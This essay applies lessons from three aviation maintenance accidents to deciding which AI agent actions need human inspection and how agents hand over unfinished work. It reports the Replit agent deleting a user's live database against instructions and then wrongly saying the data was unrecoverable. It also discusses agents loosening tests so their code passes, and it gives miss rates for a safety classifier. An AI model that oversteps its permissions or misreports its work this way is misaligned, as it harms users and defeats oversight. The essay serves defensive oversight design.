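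## British Airways 5390 (1990): a critical task on no list, and how to decide which agent steps need inspection

A required inspection protects only the tasks that someone has listed as needing one. In June 1990 a shift manager at Birmingham Airport fitted a cockpit windscreen with bolts that were too thin and signed for the job himself. No rule required a second person to check the work, and the windscreen blew out on the aircraft's next flight.

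### The flight and the bolts

The fullest account of the accident is the *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). British Airways flight 5390 left for Malaga on 10 June 1990 with 81 passengers and six crew. At about 17,300 feet, the left windscreen gave way and the escaping air pulled the captain halfway out. Cabin crew held on to him, believing he was probably dead, while the co-pilot flew to Southampton and landed 22 minutes later. The captain survived with fractures and frostbite.

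Mechanics fit the windscreen of a BAC One-Eleven, a twin-engine jet, from the outside, so cabin pressure pushes it outward. Ninety bolts hold it in place.

| Part number | Diameter (inches) | Shank length (inches) | Where investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A211-8D, the specified bolt | 0.1865–0.1895 | 0.8 | Two of the 80 bolts recovered from the old windscreen |
| A211-7D | 0.1865–0.1895 | 0.7 | The other 78 recovered from the old windscreen; six on the new one |
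| A211-8C | 0.1605–0.1639 | 0.8 | 84 on the new windscreen |

The old windscreen had stayed on for four years with bolts a tenth of an inch too short. The 84 new bolts were about 0.026 inches too thin, which was far worse because they hardly gripped the nuts. They went in because they had the same thread pitch as the correct bolt.

### How he chose them

The shift manager had fitted about six of these windscreens, but none in about two years. He glanced at the maintenance manual and decided the job was straightforward. Some of the old bolts were corroded or damaged, so he took one to the store to find replacements. He did not look up the part number in the parts catalogue because he was satisfied that the bolts he had removed were the right ones.

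The manager compared his sample bolt with the stock and correctly identified it as a 7D. The stores supervisor, who had about 16 years in the job, told him that this windscreen took 8Ds but didn't press the point. The drawer held only four or five 7Ds, so the manager drove to an unstaffed store under another part of the airport. The light was poor and the drawer labels had faded. Although he now knew the part number he wanted, he ignored the labels and held bolts against his sample until he found bolts that looked like a match but were in fact 8Cs.

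He then tightened the bolts with a screwdriver whose clutch slips at a set torque, which was 20 pound-force inches instead of the manual's 15. In later tests, the thin bolts slipped in their nuts at 4.7 on average and 12 at most, so they could not have reached the setting. But a slipping thread felt much like a slipping clutch, particularly on this screwdriver, which had old grease in it. The screwdriver bit kept falling out of its holder, so he held it in with his left hand, and his hand hid the bolt head. He felt the slip he expected on every bolt. Like the ten-second leak check at Eastern, this check gave the same result whether the work was good or bad.

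There were other signs that the bolts were wrong. The thin bolts had smaller heads, which sat visibly deeper in their holes than those on the adjacent windscreen. The following night he changed a windscreen on another aircraft and noticed that it had 8D bolts, but he thought this was because the two aircraft had different modifications.

### Why one man did the work and signed for it

The night shift was two engineers short, and the four extra people who helped on other nights did not work Fridays. The airline did not need the aircraft the next day, but it had booked a team on overtime to wash it at 6.30 in the morning. A similar team had come in the week before and had nothing to do. The manager wanted the aircraft ready for the wash, so he did the job himself between about three and five. It was his first night shift in about five weeks, and he had slept for an hour and a half that evening.

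British Airways allowed an authorised engineer to do most work within his trade and sign for it without supervision. The shift manager normally reviewed his engineers' work, which gave it some protection, but he was the only person on the shift whose own work nobody reviewed. By taking on the job himself, he also stopped supervising the others.

The maintenance manual divided the windscreen change into steps, but the airline's paperwork recorded it as a single step. The entry reads, in effect, "windscreen replaced", with a note that the functional check, which covered the windscreen's heater, was satisfactory. No rule required pressurising the cabin on the ground, so the bolts were first tested with passengers on board.

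AAIB investigators blamed the manager's habits as well as the system. British Airways pointed to his exemplary record, but he had an explanation for every departure from procedure, and the investigators concluded he had probably worked this way for a long time. Nobody in management watched shift managers at work, so a good record was weak evidence that he followed procedure. When the airline sampled windscreen bolts on its other One-Elevens after the accident, it found short ones on two aircraft. A second airline found them on two of its four. Wrong bolts were evidently common but had not yet caused harm on these aircraft.

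### Why the windscreen was on no list

British rules already required duplicate inspections (inspections by a second person) for control systems. In 1985 the regulator, the CAA, extended them to "vital points", defined as any point where a single assembly error could lead to catastrophe. The CAA did not intend this to cover parts with many fasteners. It also exempted heavier aircraft of older types, including the One-Eleven. Even without the exemption, the manufacturer would not have expected the windscreen to count as a vital point.

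Leaving the windscreen off the list made some sense, because if one of its 90 bolts was bad, the other 89 would hold it, and far fewer than 90 could have resisted the pressure. But that reasoning only works for errors that affect one bolt at a time. Here one man chose nearly all the bolts in one trip to one drawer, so a single mistake affected 84 of them. The definition needed to be based on the number of separate decisions behind the fasteners rather than the number of fasteners.

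The AAIB found that an independent inspection would very probably have caught the error. It recommended that the CAA review whether people should certify their own safety-critical work when no functional check follows, and what should count as a "single" assembly error.

### How organisations find critical tasks now

The CAA tells organisations to review certain task types, from flight controls to gearboxes, but the list still does not include windscreens. An organisation that reviewed only the listed types would miss the windscreen again, even though an error there could directly endanger the flight, which is the legal test.

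Under the guidance, each organisation therefore also has to state what information it uses to find critical tasks. Suitable sources include manufacturer data, accident reports, incident investigations, occurrence reports, flight data, audits, monitoring of normal operations and training feedback. EASA's *Annex II to ED Decision 2022/011/R* (2022) added the results of independent inspections. The United Arab Emirates' version, as reproduced in Sofema Online's *UAE GCAA CAR 145.48 Critical Maintenance Task Process Review*, is slightly broader, including error-capturing methods in general. The wording is that these sources "may be used", so an organisation can choose among them.

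France's aviation authority objected to much of this when EASA consulted on the rules (*Comment Response Document 2012-04*, 2013). It wanted manufacturers to identify the critical tasks, because a maintenance organisation doesn't have the full analysis of what each failure would do. Two organisations working on the same type of aircraft could produce quite different lists. They would also have a reason to keep those lists short, since each inspection costs money and a competitor may not be doing it.

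EASA accepted that organisations' lists might differ, but expected the differences to be limited because organisations share common guidance and regulators approve their procedures. It also argued that whether a task is critical depends partly on what the maintenance disturbs. A manufacturer can say what happens if a part fails, but the maintenance organisation knows how its staff take the aircraft apart. Both arguments apply to agents. The developer of a database tool knows which commands destroy data, but only the company using it knows which database holds the customer records.

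### When the list is too long

The obvious response to Flight 5390 would be to inspect more. In 2013, New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) recommended widening the range of duplicate inspections, after two inquiries found that limiting them to critical control systems left errors elsewhere undetected.

But inspectors have limited time and attention. *Duplicate Inspections* (2023), a post on a blog about human factors in maintenance, warns that overusing duplicate inspections with too few staff leads people to skimp on them. In the New Zealand CAA's *Duplicate inspection*, Alaska White, the regulator's human factors adviser, worries about inspectors who see good work because they expect to find it. Neither source measures the effect, but it is plausible, and it would be stronger when inspecting the work of agents, which can produce more requests for approval in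 an hour than a hangar produces in a week.

Airbus raised a related problem in its comments to EASA. The draft defined critical tasks partly as those that could "produce a system malfunction", but some malfunctions don't matter to the flight. Airbus suggested limiting the definition to errors that could "directly" endanger the flight, and the rule now includes that word. A company that designates every agent command that could cause an error as critical would make the same mistake as the draft.

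Changing the work so that a mistake does less damage is a better way to shorten the list than removing steps whose inspections never find anything. The blog post also cautions against removing those steps, since a lack of findings can give people a false sense of security.

### A test for agent steps

Four questions, drawn from the windscreen case, can sort an agent's steps:

- Could an error in this step cause serious harm?
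- Can someone reverse it before the harm occurs?
- Would a later step reveal it in time?
- Does anything else stand between the error and the harm?

A step needs inspection if an error could do serious harm and none of the other three answers describes a safeguard that someone has tried. A backup counts if someone has restored data from it, and a test counts if it has correctly rejected bad work. Two safeguards that depend on the same assumption, as the 84 bolts did, count as one.

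The windscreen replacement needed inspection on every one of these questions. Losing the windscreen could kill people, nobody could replace it in flight, nobody did a pressure check afterwards, and no manager reviewed the work.

| Agent step | Serious harm? | Reversible in time? | Would a later step reveal it? | Other protection? | Inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary project file | Rarely | Nothing to reverse | Not needed | Limits on which files it can open | No |
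| Edit code on a branch, a separate working copy | Only after merging | Yes | Usually, in tests and review | The merge itself | At the merge |
| Delete production data, the live records of a business | Yes | Only from a tested backup | Often too late | Often none | Before it runs |
| Widen access rights | Yes | The setting, but not a leak | Seldom, as nothing breaks | Perhaps an access monitor | Before it runs |
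| Send an external email | Depends on content and recipient | No | Too late | Perhaps a delay before sending | If it contains commitments or private data |
| Alter a test | Yes, indirectly | Yes, if someone notices | No, the test was the later step | Perhaps a reviewer | Yes |

Reading a file is usually harmless, but the file can contain passwords or text that an attacker planted to redirect the agent. Inspecting every read would overwhelm the reviewer, so it makes more sense to keep secrets out of the agent's reach and to inspect the steps that could send information out.

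Calling a step "reversible" requires care, as changes to access rights show. An administrator can make a public folder private again in seconds, but cannot take back a copy that a stranger has already downloaded. Nobody inside the company would notice a problem either, because the folder still works for the people who are supposed to use it.

Changing a test is the step most easily missed, because it looks like any other edit on a branch and is easy to undo. Ordinary edits can go uninspected because tests will catch the bad ones. If an agent loosens a test so that its own code passes, it removes that protection from that code and from every later edit that relies on the same test. Sometimes the test is wrong and the agent is right to change it, so a reviewer should see the old version, the new one and the reason for the change, preferably before looking at the code that now passes.

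An aircraft inspector can wait until the job is finished, because the danger begins with the flight. When an agent deletes records, the danger begins when the command runs, so the inspector has to check the prepared command, the database it will run on and the backup before the agent can execute it.

Someone other than the agent should decide which steps need inspection, before the job starts. The shift manager at Birmingham thought his task was easy. An agent that misjudges a step is likely to misjudge how dangerous it is too.

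### How agent products classify actions

Agent developers have drawn similar lines, with varying success. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) covers an early agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. OpenAI first ran it on 100 ordinary requests without safeguards and found 13 errors, five of which were severe or hard to reverse, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as purchases and emails. The agent itself decided when to ask, and across 607 test tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked 92% of the time on average. In the remaining 8%, the person had no chance to refuse.

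The *Model Context Protocol* specification (2025), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools, leaves part of the decision to the tool's developer, who can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and as confined to a closed system or in contact with the outside world. A tool that can change things counts as destructive unless its developer marks it otherwise, which is a sensible default. The marks are only hints, and the specification warns against relying on those from an untrusted source. They also describe the tool rather than a particular use of it, so a database update command has the same marks whether it is run on a test copy, where it is routine, or on the live database, where it is possibly disastrous.

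*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a third approach, used in a setting for Anthropic's coding agent. The agent can read and search freely, and it can also edit files inside the project freely because the developer can review and undo those edits later. A separate model judges most other actions, such as shell commands, and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user authorised. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It also let through about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though the sample is small enough that the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

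These tiers account for harm and reversibility fairly well, but less well for whether a later step would reveal an error. A test edit, for example, counts as an edit inside the project, so it goes ahead without the extra check. A company that relies on its tests would need to add its own rule, such as requiring a named reviewer before anyone can merge a changed test.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose service builds and runs software from written requests, deleted a user's live database. The user, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, and had been posting daily about building an application with the agent. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a database command that wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

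The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. The model produced that text after the event, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed publicly that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable. No independent body investigated, so the details rest mainly on Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply.

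By the four questions, the deletion belonged on any list of steps that need inspection. The harm was serious, and no later step could have revealed the error in time. A backup existed, but the user did not know whether it worked, and the agent gave him the wrong answer. The only other protection was his instruction to leave things alone, which the agent could read but nothing in the system enforced.

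An approval button might not have helped much if it had shown Lemkin only the command. Developers routinely run such commands during development to make a database's structure match the code. A reviewer would have needed to see that this one would run on the live database and delete its records.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan without changing anything. He also pointed users to the restore function. Separation does more than an inspection could, because an agent working on a development copy can make the same mistake without affecting customer records. It also shortens the list of steps to inspect. Most database commands no longer need a second person to check them, so that person can give proper attention to the few that reach live data.

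## Continental Express 2574 (1991): a half-finished task passed to the next shift, and agents that resume each other's work

On the evening of 10 September 1991, an inspector at Continental Express's hangar in Houston took a row of screws out of an aircraft's tail. His shift ended before the job was finished, and the night shift never learned that the screws were out. The aircraft broke up in flight the next morning, killing all 14 people on board. Nobody had signed for removing the screws, because a signature was due only when the job was complete, whereas at Eastern a mechanic had signed for a step that nobody had done.

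### The evening shift

The aircraft was an Embraer 120, a twin-engine turboprop. Its horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, sits on top of the fin, about 20 feet above the ground. Deice boots, strips that remove ice, cover the stabiliser's left and right leading edges. To change a boot, mechanics normally remove the whole leading edge on that side. About 47 screws on top and about 47 underneath hold each leading edge in place.

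The airline had scheduled both boots for replacement that night. According to the NTSB's *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992), the aircraft came into the hangar at about 9.30 p.m., an hour before the evening shift ended. The job was assigned to the night shift, but the evening supervisor in charge of the aircraft told two mechanics to remove both boots to give the night shift a head start. He left the task cards in the night shift's package. He later explained that, with so little time left, he had not thought the mechanics needed them.

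An inspector who had finished his own work offered to help. He was the smallest of the group, so he climbed on top of the stabiliser and removed the upper screws on both sides. By 10.30 the mechanics had stripped much of the right boot but had not got to the left side. The left boot looked untouched from the floor, although only its lower screws still held it on.

### What the night shift heard

Under the airline's manual, mechanics passing on unfinished work were to brief their supervisor and write on the back of the task card, and supervisors were to brief each other and fill in a turnover form. The NTSB judged these procedures adequate, but that night none of them got the information about the left side to the people who needed it.

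The mechanics had no cards to write on. The inspectors kept their own turnover sheet, but the night inspector came in early and read it before his colleague had written anything. The colleague later wrote only that he had helped remove the boots, without mentioning screws or the left side.

The night supervisor asked whether work on the left side had started, but he asked an evening supervisor who was responsible for a different aircraft. That supervisor looked up at the tail and said no. One of the mechanics then tried to report to the same supervisor, who sent him to find someone on the night shift. The mechanic later said he had told a night mechanic about the upper left screws. The night mechanic, who was not assigned to the aircraft, was not sure he had heard this. He said he had passed the message to a colleague, but the colleague did not remember receiving it. The evening supervisor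 who had ordered the work went home without speaking to any of the other supervisors.

The inspector had also left physical evidence, the screws in a bag on the lift. After refitting the right side, a night mechanic had about a dozen screws left over, but he had replaced many damaged ones with new ones, so this did not surprise him. Leftover parts, which Eastern adopted as a warning for its seals, are a useful warning only if the mechanic knows how many to expect. Another inspector climbed onto the stabiliser to help with the right side, but by then the aircraft was outside in the dark, and he did not notice the empty holes on the left.

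### The blank card

The night supervisor had time for only one boot, so he postponed the left one and returned the new part to stock. Before releasing the aircraft, he checked the back of the left boot's card for signs of unfinished work. It was blank, and he sent the aircraft to the gate for a 7 a.m. departure.

He took the blank to mean that nobody had touched the left side, but it could equally mean that somebody had worked on it without writing it down. If people sign only when a job is complete, the card looks the same from when the first screw comes out until the last one is back in. This rarely matters while the same person stays on the job, because that person remembers. It mattered in Houston because the people changed and the job was then postponed. If the night shift had gone ahead with the left boot, someone would have climbed up to remove the upper screws and found them gone.

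The first flight, to Laredo, reached only 216 knots and landed safely, though one passenger recalled vibrations that rattled his drink can. On the way back the aircraft was descending at 260 knots, within its limits, when the left leading edge tore off.

The NTSB concluded that the boot change should have been a required inspection item, which the airline disputed. The night inspector signed for the right boot after a cursory walk around the tail. A proper inspection in good light might have found the screws missing from the left side, but only by luck, because the inspector would have been checking the right side and the records didn't show that anyone had started work on the left.

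The NTSB put the primary blame on maintenance and inspection staff who did not follow procedures, and it named management as a contributing cause. One board member, John Lauber, dissented, arguing that management had allowed departures from procedure to become normal, which made a string of failures probable. Mechanics, inspectors and supervisors from two shifts all departed from the handover procedure on the same evening, which supports his argument.

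### Recording what someone has taken apart

The simplest remedy is to make an entry when something is disturbed as well as when it is restored. The inspector would have signed before he took out the first screw, and the entry would have stayed open until somebody signed that the screws were back. The night supervisor's check of the card would then have revealed the unfinished work. This requires whoever is doing the work to have the card, including a colleague who is only helping.

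A written handover gives the next shift another chance to catch unfinished work. In a good handover, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the people leaving prepare, the two groups exchange information, and the people arriving cross-check it. In Houston, the arriving shift could have cross-checked by looking at the top of the stabiliser while the evening mechanics were still there to answer questions.

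The last remedy is to check for open entries before release. The check can find only entries that somebody opened, and nobody had opened one for the disturbed door plug that later blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282.

When a shift or personnel change interrupts a task, the European rule requires that "relevant information shall be adequately communicated between outgoing and incoming personnel", in the wording of the UK CAA's *145.A.47 Production planning*. The organisation has to decide what is relevant and adequate. Continental Express's manual was much more specific, so more detailed instructions would probably not have saved the aircraft. An entry that someone must open before the work can start is harder to skip than a briefing at the end of a shift, when people want to go home.

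### Agents that start from notes

AI agents also hand over unfinished work. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and a long job produces more than that. The harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools) then usually performs compaction. It has the model summarise the work so far, discards most or all of the history and continues from the summary. Work can also pass to a new session or a different agent. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that products such as Codex and Claude Code already support jobs that last several days and many sessions.

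*RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, includes the instruction its agents receive for writing a handoff summary to another agent. The summary should cover progress and decisions, constraints and observations, next steps, and any data needed to continue. The Houston inspector's entry would have passed as a report of progress, and the instruction doesn't specifically require the agent to list what it has taken apart and not yet put back. The agent also isn't allowed to call tools while writing, so it has to rely on the conversation and cannot check the state of its work.

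*Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues, without measurements, that an agent cannot detect errors in a summary from the summary alone. Similarly, the night supervisor could not tell from the blank card alone that it was wrong.

### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long coding job to a project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic's method keeps the state of the job in files. In the first session, an "initializer" agent turns the request into a list of features. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* describes the list for a copy of Anthropic's chat website, which had more than 200 features, each with test steps and marked "passes: false".

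The blog *Seven Mental · 心智七篇* summarises the routine for each later session. The agent reads the progress notes and the log of saved changes, picks one feature, builds it, and tests it in a browser as a user would. It then saves its work and updates the feature's status, which is the only part of the list it may edit. Anthropic stores the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to alter or delete entries there than in ordinary text.

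A skipped step stays visible on the list, as it does on a task card. The list is better than the Houston card in one way, because every feature starts out marked as failing and the agent has to run a test before it can call anything finished. The result still depends on what the test can detect. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary that shares the post's title, notes that the browser tool has trouble with some pop-up windows.

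The list also gives a half-built feature the same status as an untouched one, which would have mattered in Houston. The left boot would have been marked "passes: false" both before and after the inspector took out the screws. Anthropic's method reduces this danger by having each session finish and save one feature before starting the next, so that few features are half-built at any moment. The night mechanics likewise agreed not to start on the left side until they had finished the right.

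Under this method, the agent that builds a feature also marks it as passing. In a later design, Anthropic divided the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator. Methods like these may need frequent revision. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that a harness encodes assumptions about a model's weaknesses, which can become outdated as models improve.

### How much a handover note helps

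In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured what happens when one coding agent takes over from another. They had an agent running a Qwen model start 75 software repair tasks and interrupted it at set points, such as its first edit or first test result. This produced 181 half-finished jobs. Three successor models then resumed each job from the same files, once with each of four kinds of handover, making 2,172 runs in all. The table gives the median number of events, meaning the successor's actions and the tool results it received, and the share of jobs that ended in a working repair.

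| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Files and full log | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Files and free-form summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Files and structured note | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

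Any record of the earlier work saved a lot of effort but improved the results less. With either kind of note, the rise in solved jobs was statistically significant only for Devstral. The full log did best on both measures, but it made the opening prompt about nine times as long as a note did and would soon become impractical on a longer job.

The structured note did no better overall than a free-form summary, but it lets a reviewer see at once if a field is empty. KC and Budathoki also filled some fields automatically from the logs, such as which files had changed and which test had run last, so those entries did not depend on the outgoing agent's account. In 10 of the 181 jobs, the interrupted edit had broken something that worked before, much as the missing screws had. All three models were fairly small and had openly available weights, so stronger agents may need the notes less.

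### What summaries lose

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models at writing the summaries. It took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped each one partway, and had twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then had to finish from the summary, with no more actions than the original run had needed. The agent succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. The tight limits on length and actions make this a severe test.

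As interruptions came later, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% on web research but rose from 64.0% to 86.1% on coding. A coding agent's progress is in the files, where its successor can find it, but most of a research agent's findings exist only in its history.

Some failed runs repeated finished work because the summary had left something out. In others, a guess appeared in the summary as fact, and this was more common in the runs that stopped too early. The night supervisor in Houston had a similar problem when he based his plan on an answer that came from a glance at the tail.

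Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much less damage to performance. They ran agents on long research and programming jobs and varied how early compaction began. Scores barely changed for two models with large context windows. Their explanation is that the agents could recover most of what they lost by rereading their own files, which fits the coding results in CompAct-Bench.

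The rules of the job were not in those files. One set of tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. These figures cover only two programming tasks, and an AI model judged which rules remained. But Salle and colleagues found the same tendency in real sessions between developers and agents, where summaries lost instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they lost descriptions of what to build.

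So an agent can finish the job, pass its tests and still break a rule it no longer has. In one example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary drops the user's constraint and keeps only the instruction to delete promotional and spam emails. The paper proposes storing such constraints separately from the summary. An easy first step would be to copy the user's instructions word for word into every handover.

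A successor needs to see the few important facts when it starts. Saving the full history is not enough on its own. When Salle's team gave agents a file with everything from before the compaction, scores did not improve.

### A bad and a good handover entry

Suppose an agent is moving a company's nightly invoice emails to a new email service. It has paused the old sending job and is still setting up the new one when its context window fills. A bad entry might be:

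> Helped move invoice emails to the new service. Template finished and tests passing. Next step: complete the switch.

All of this could be true, and a successor could still postpone the switch until next week without realising that no customer will get an invoice in the meantime. A good entry for the same moment would be:

> - **Disturbed and not restored:** The old invoice job has been paused since 14:10. No invoices will go out tonight unless someone restarts it or finishes the switch. The scheduler log is attached.
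> - **Finished and tested:** The new invoice template is finished. Three test emails arrived at internal addresses. The delivery log is attached.
> - **Not tested:** Invoices with attachments have not been tested.
> - **Not started:** Work on payment reminders has not started. The old reminder job is still running.
> - **User's instruction, word for word:** "Don't email any customers from the new service until I've approved the template." The user has not yet approved it.
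> - **First check needed:** The state of the old invoice job needs to be checked in the scheduler itself.

The first line serves the same purpose as the entry that was missing in Houston. The line on reminders also matters because it lets the reader distinguish a job nobody has started from one somebody forgot to record.

Every command the agent runs passes through the harness, so the harness can open an entry whenever a command pauses, disables or removes something, without relying on the agent to do it. It can then keep the job open until another command reverses the change or a named person accepts it as permanent.

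## Air Midwest 5481 (2003): an inspector who had supervised the work, and AI models that check AI models

On 8 January 2003, a commuter aircraft crashed just after taking off from Charlotte, North Carolina, and all 21 people on board died. Two nights earlier, a mechanic had adjusted the cables that control the aircraft's pitch. Unlike the windscreen replacement at Birmingham, this job was on the airline's list of required inspections, and an inspector checked the work and stamped the form. But that inspector had also been training the mechanic on the job that night, and had agreed with him on which steps to skip.

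### The flight

The aircraft was a Beechcraft 1900D, a twin-engine turboprop with 19 passenger seats. Its elevators, hinged panels at the back of the tail, push the nose up or down. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004), they should have moved 14 to 15 degrees in the nose-down direction, but after the maintenance they stopped at about 7.

On take-off the nose kept rising, although the pilots were pushing the control column fully forward. The nose reached 54 degrees above the horizon and the speed dropped to 31 knots. The aircraft fell and hit a maintenance hangar.

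The airplane had made nine flights since the maintenance, and none of the pilots had noticed anything wrong. One handed it over as "a good flying airplane". The tenth flight was full, and its weight was too far back. Engineers express an aircraft's balance point as a percentage of the wing's average width from front to back, and the rear limit for this type was 40%. The crew calculated 37.8% using the airline's approved average weights for people and bags, but investigators later put the true figure at 45.5%.

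With that loading, the aircraft needed 9 to 10 degrees of nose-down elevator to take off and climb. The NTSB concluded that neither the restricted elevators nor the bad loading would have caused the crash alone. The crew should have been able to fly the aircraft with full elevator travel, and they might have managed with only 7 degrees of nose-down elevator if the loading had been legal.

The nine good flights were weak evidence that the work was sound, because the aircraft had been lighter each time and its balance point further forward. Similarly, an agent's change to a payment system can run without trouble until the first busy day.

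### The job in Huntington

Air Midwest had hired one company to run its maintenance station in Huntington, West Virginia, and that company had hired another to supply the mechanics. None of the seven maintenance staff on duty that night worked for the airline, whose only representative at the station worked days.

The work card told the mechanic to check the tension of the elevator cables, and he found it too low. The aircraft's manual had no separate procedure for adjusting the tension. The manufacturer expected mechanics to carry out the whole rigging procedure, which sets the cables, rods and stops so that the elevators move as far as they should. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA, points out that neither the card nor the manual stated this outright.

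The mechanic had rigged flight controls on other aircraft but never on this type. The inspector had rigged an elevator system once. They discussed the procedure and decided that several of its steps were necessary only when replacing a cable. The mechanic skipped nine steps that applied to the aircraft. The inspector thought the mechanic was experienced enough to need little supervision, so during the work he left to train another mechanic and examine an engine, then returned for the final check.

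The inspector told investigators that he did not think the manufacturer meant mechanics to follow the entire procedure, and that nobody had followed all of it for earlier tension adjustments. In a 2002 survey that the NTSB cites, 62% of mechanics said they had at some time used a method they considered better than the written one.

### The skipped step that would have exposed the fault

One of the nine steps calibrated the flight data recorder, which logs the aircraft's movements for investigators. This step was unrelated to the safety of the elevators, but it required the mechanic to set them to eight positions, starting at 14 degrees nose-down, and write down what the recorder showed at each. He could not have set the first position, because the elevators stopped at 7 degrees.

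Most of the skipped steps concerned individual parts, but the recorder calibration required the elevators to reach a stated angle, so the NTSB thought it would probably have alerted the mechanic and the inspector. The mechanic skipped it because he thought the recorder didn't need calibrating. The inspector thought the aircraft had no recorder, although the unit was in plain view in a cargo compartment.

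Both men checked the finished work. The mechanic moved the control column through its full range a few times, but nobody stood at the tail to watch the elevators. The inspector moved the elevators by hand with a travel board (a template marked in degrees) attached, and judged their travel to be "within limits". Later tests and the recorder's data showed that the travel could not have been within limits.

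The fault was almost impossible to notice from the cockpit. In ground tests, the column moved only an inch less than normal over its whole range, and three pilots who tried both settings felt no difference. The recorder's sensor was attached near the column, so it logged 16 degrees when the elevators were at 7. Anyone looking only at that number would have concluded that the elevators had their full travel.

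The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to require a complete functional check at the end of maintenance on any critical flight system. One mechanic would push and pull the control wheel to its limits while another, level with the tail, measured the angle of the elevators on a travel board. The manufacturer had added a similar check to its procedure about a month after the crash.

A check like this works even if nobody knows which step went wrong. Investigators never established exactly what the mechanic had done to the cables, but the measurement would have shown that the result was bad. The check also catches errors by a mechanic who believes he followed the procedure. The recorder calibration, by contrast, was useful only by luck, since some elevator procedures do not include it.

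### An inspection that broke no rule

The FAA investigated the inspector for giving on-the-job training and told him in September 2003 that it had not established a violation. It reached the same conclusion about the mechanic and the foreman. The rule against inspecting one's own work did not apply because the inspector had only helped decide how to adjust the cables and had not adjusted them himself.

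The NTSB considered this a gap in the rule. A required inspection is supposed to provide "a second set of eyes", and an inspector who has taught the mechanic the task can't fully provide that. The NTSB recommended that the FAA prohibit inspectors from inspecting any task they had trained the mechanic to do.

The regulation does not include the ban. Section 121.371(c) and the matching rule for smaller operators, the eCFR's *§ 135.429 Required inspection personnel*, still bar only the person who did the work from inspecting it. The FAA's *AC 120-16F* (2012), an earlier edition of its main guidance on maintenance programmes, does not mention trainers in its chapter on required inspections. In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter prompted by another incident, the board renewed three of its recommendations from the Charlotte crash, but not the one for this ban.

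A ban might not have been enough, because Air Midwest already had something close to one. Its manual made the foreman responsible for ensuring that someone other than the inspector did the training, but inspectors did most of it. The airline's representative could see this in the training records he reviewed every day, and the inspector said the representative had never raised it. Inspectors had trained this inspector too, and he thought it was normal. On a small night shift full of new mechanics, the person most able to teach a job is often the one who has to inspect it, so separating the roles requires another experienced person as well as a rule.

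Independence does not make someone a good inspector either. The 2010 letter concerns an Air Wisconsin jet that landed in Philadelphia with one main landing gear still up. Nobody was injured. A mechanic had replaced the latch that holds the gear up. He had never done the job before, and nobody had trained or supervised him. One bolt had missed the latch. The inspector had no shared decision to defend, but he had never inspected such a latch and could not see the bolts well. He found three other faults on it but did not notice the bolt. He then watched the cockpit display while the gear moved, saw nothing wrong, and left out part of the required test. The NTSB thought that releasing the gear manually, as the procedure required, would probably have revealed the fault.

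### The arithmetic of a second check

How much a second check helps depends on two numbers:

**Escape rate = the worker's error rate × the chance that the inspector misses an error the worker has made**

The inspector's general error rate can replace this conditional rate only if the inspector's errors are independent of the worker's. If they are, and each would get 5% of jobs wrong, one error would escape in every 400 jobs. The crew of Eastern 855 wrongly assumed independence when they thought it almost impossible for three engines to lose their oil at once.

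In an invented example, a worker makes 50 errors in 1,000 jobs. An independent inspector misses 10% of them, whatever their cause. A different inspector shares a misunderstanding that led the worker to make 40 of the 50 errors. This inspector also misses 10% of the ordinary slips, but misses 95% of the errors caused by the misunderstanding.

| Inspector | Type of error | Errors | Share missed | Errors that escape |
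|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | All | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Shares the worker's misunderstanding | Ordinary slips | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Shares the worker's misunderstanding | Errors from the shared belief | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| Shares the worker's misunderstanding | All | 50 | 78% | 39 |

The independent inspector catches 45 errors and the one with the shared misunderstanding catches 11, so this misunderstanding removes about three-quarters of the benefit. The second inspector isn't careless and would do as well as the first on a test with loose bolts and other ordinary slips.

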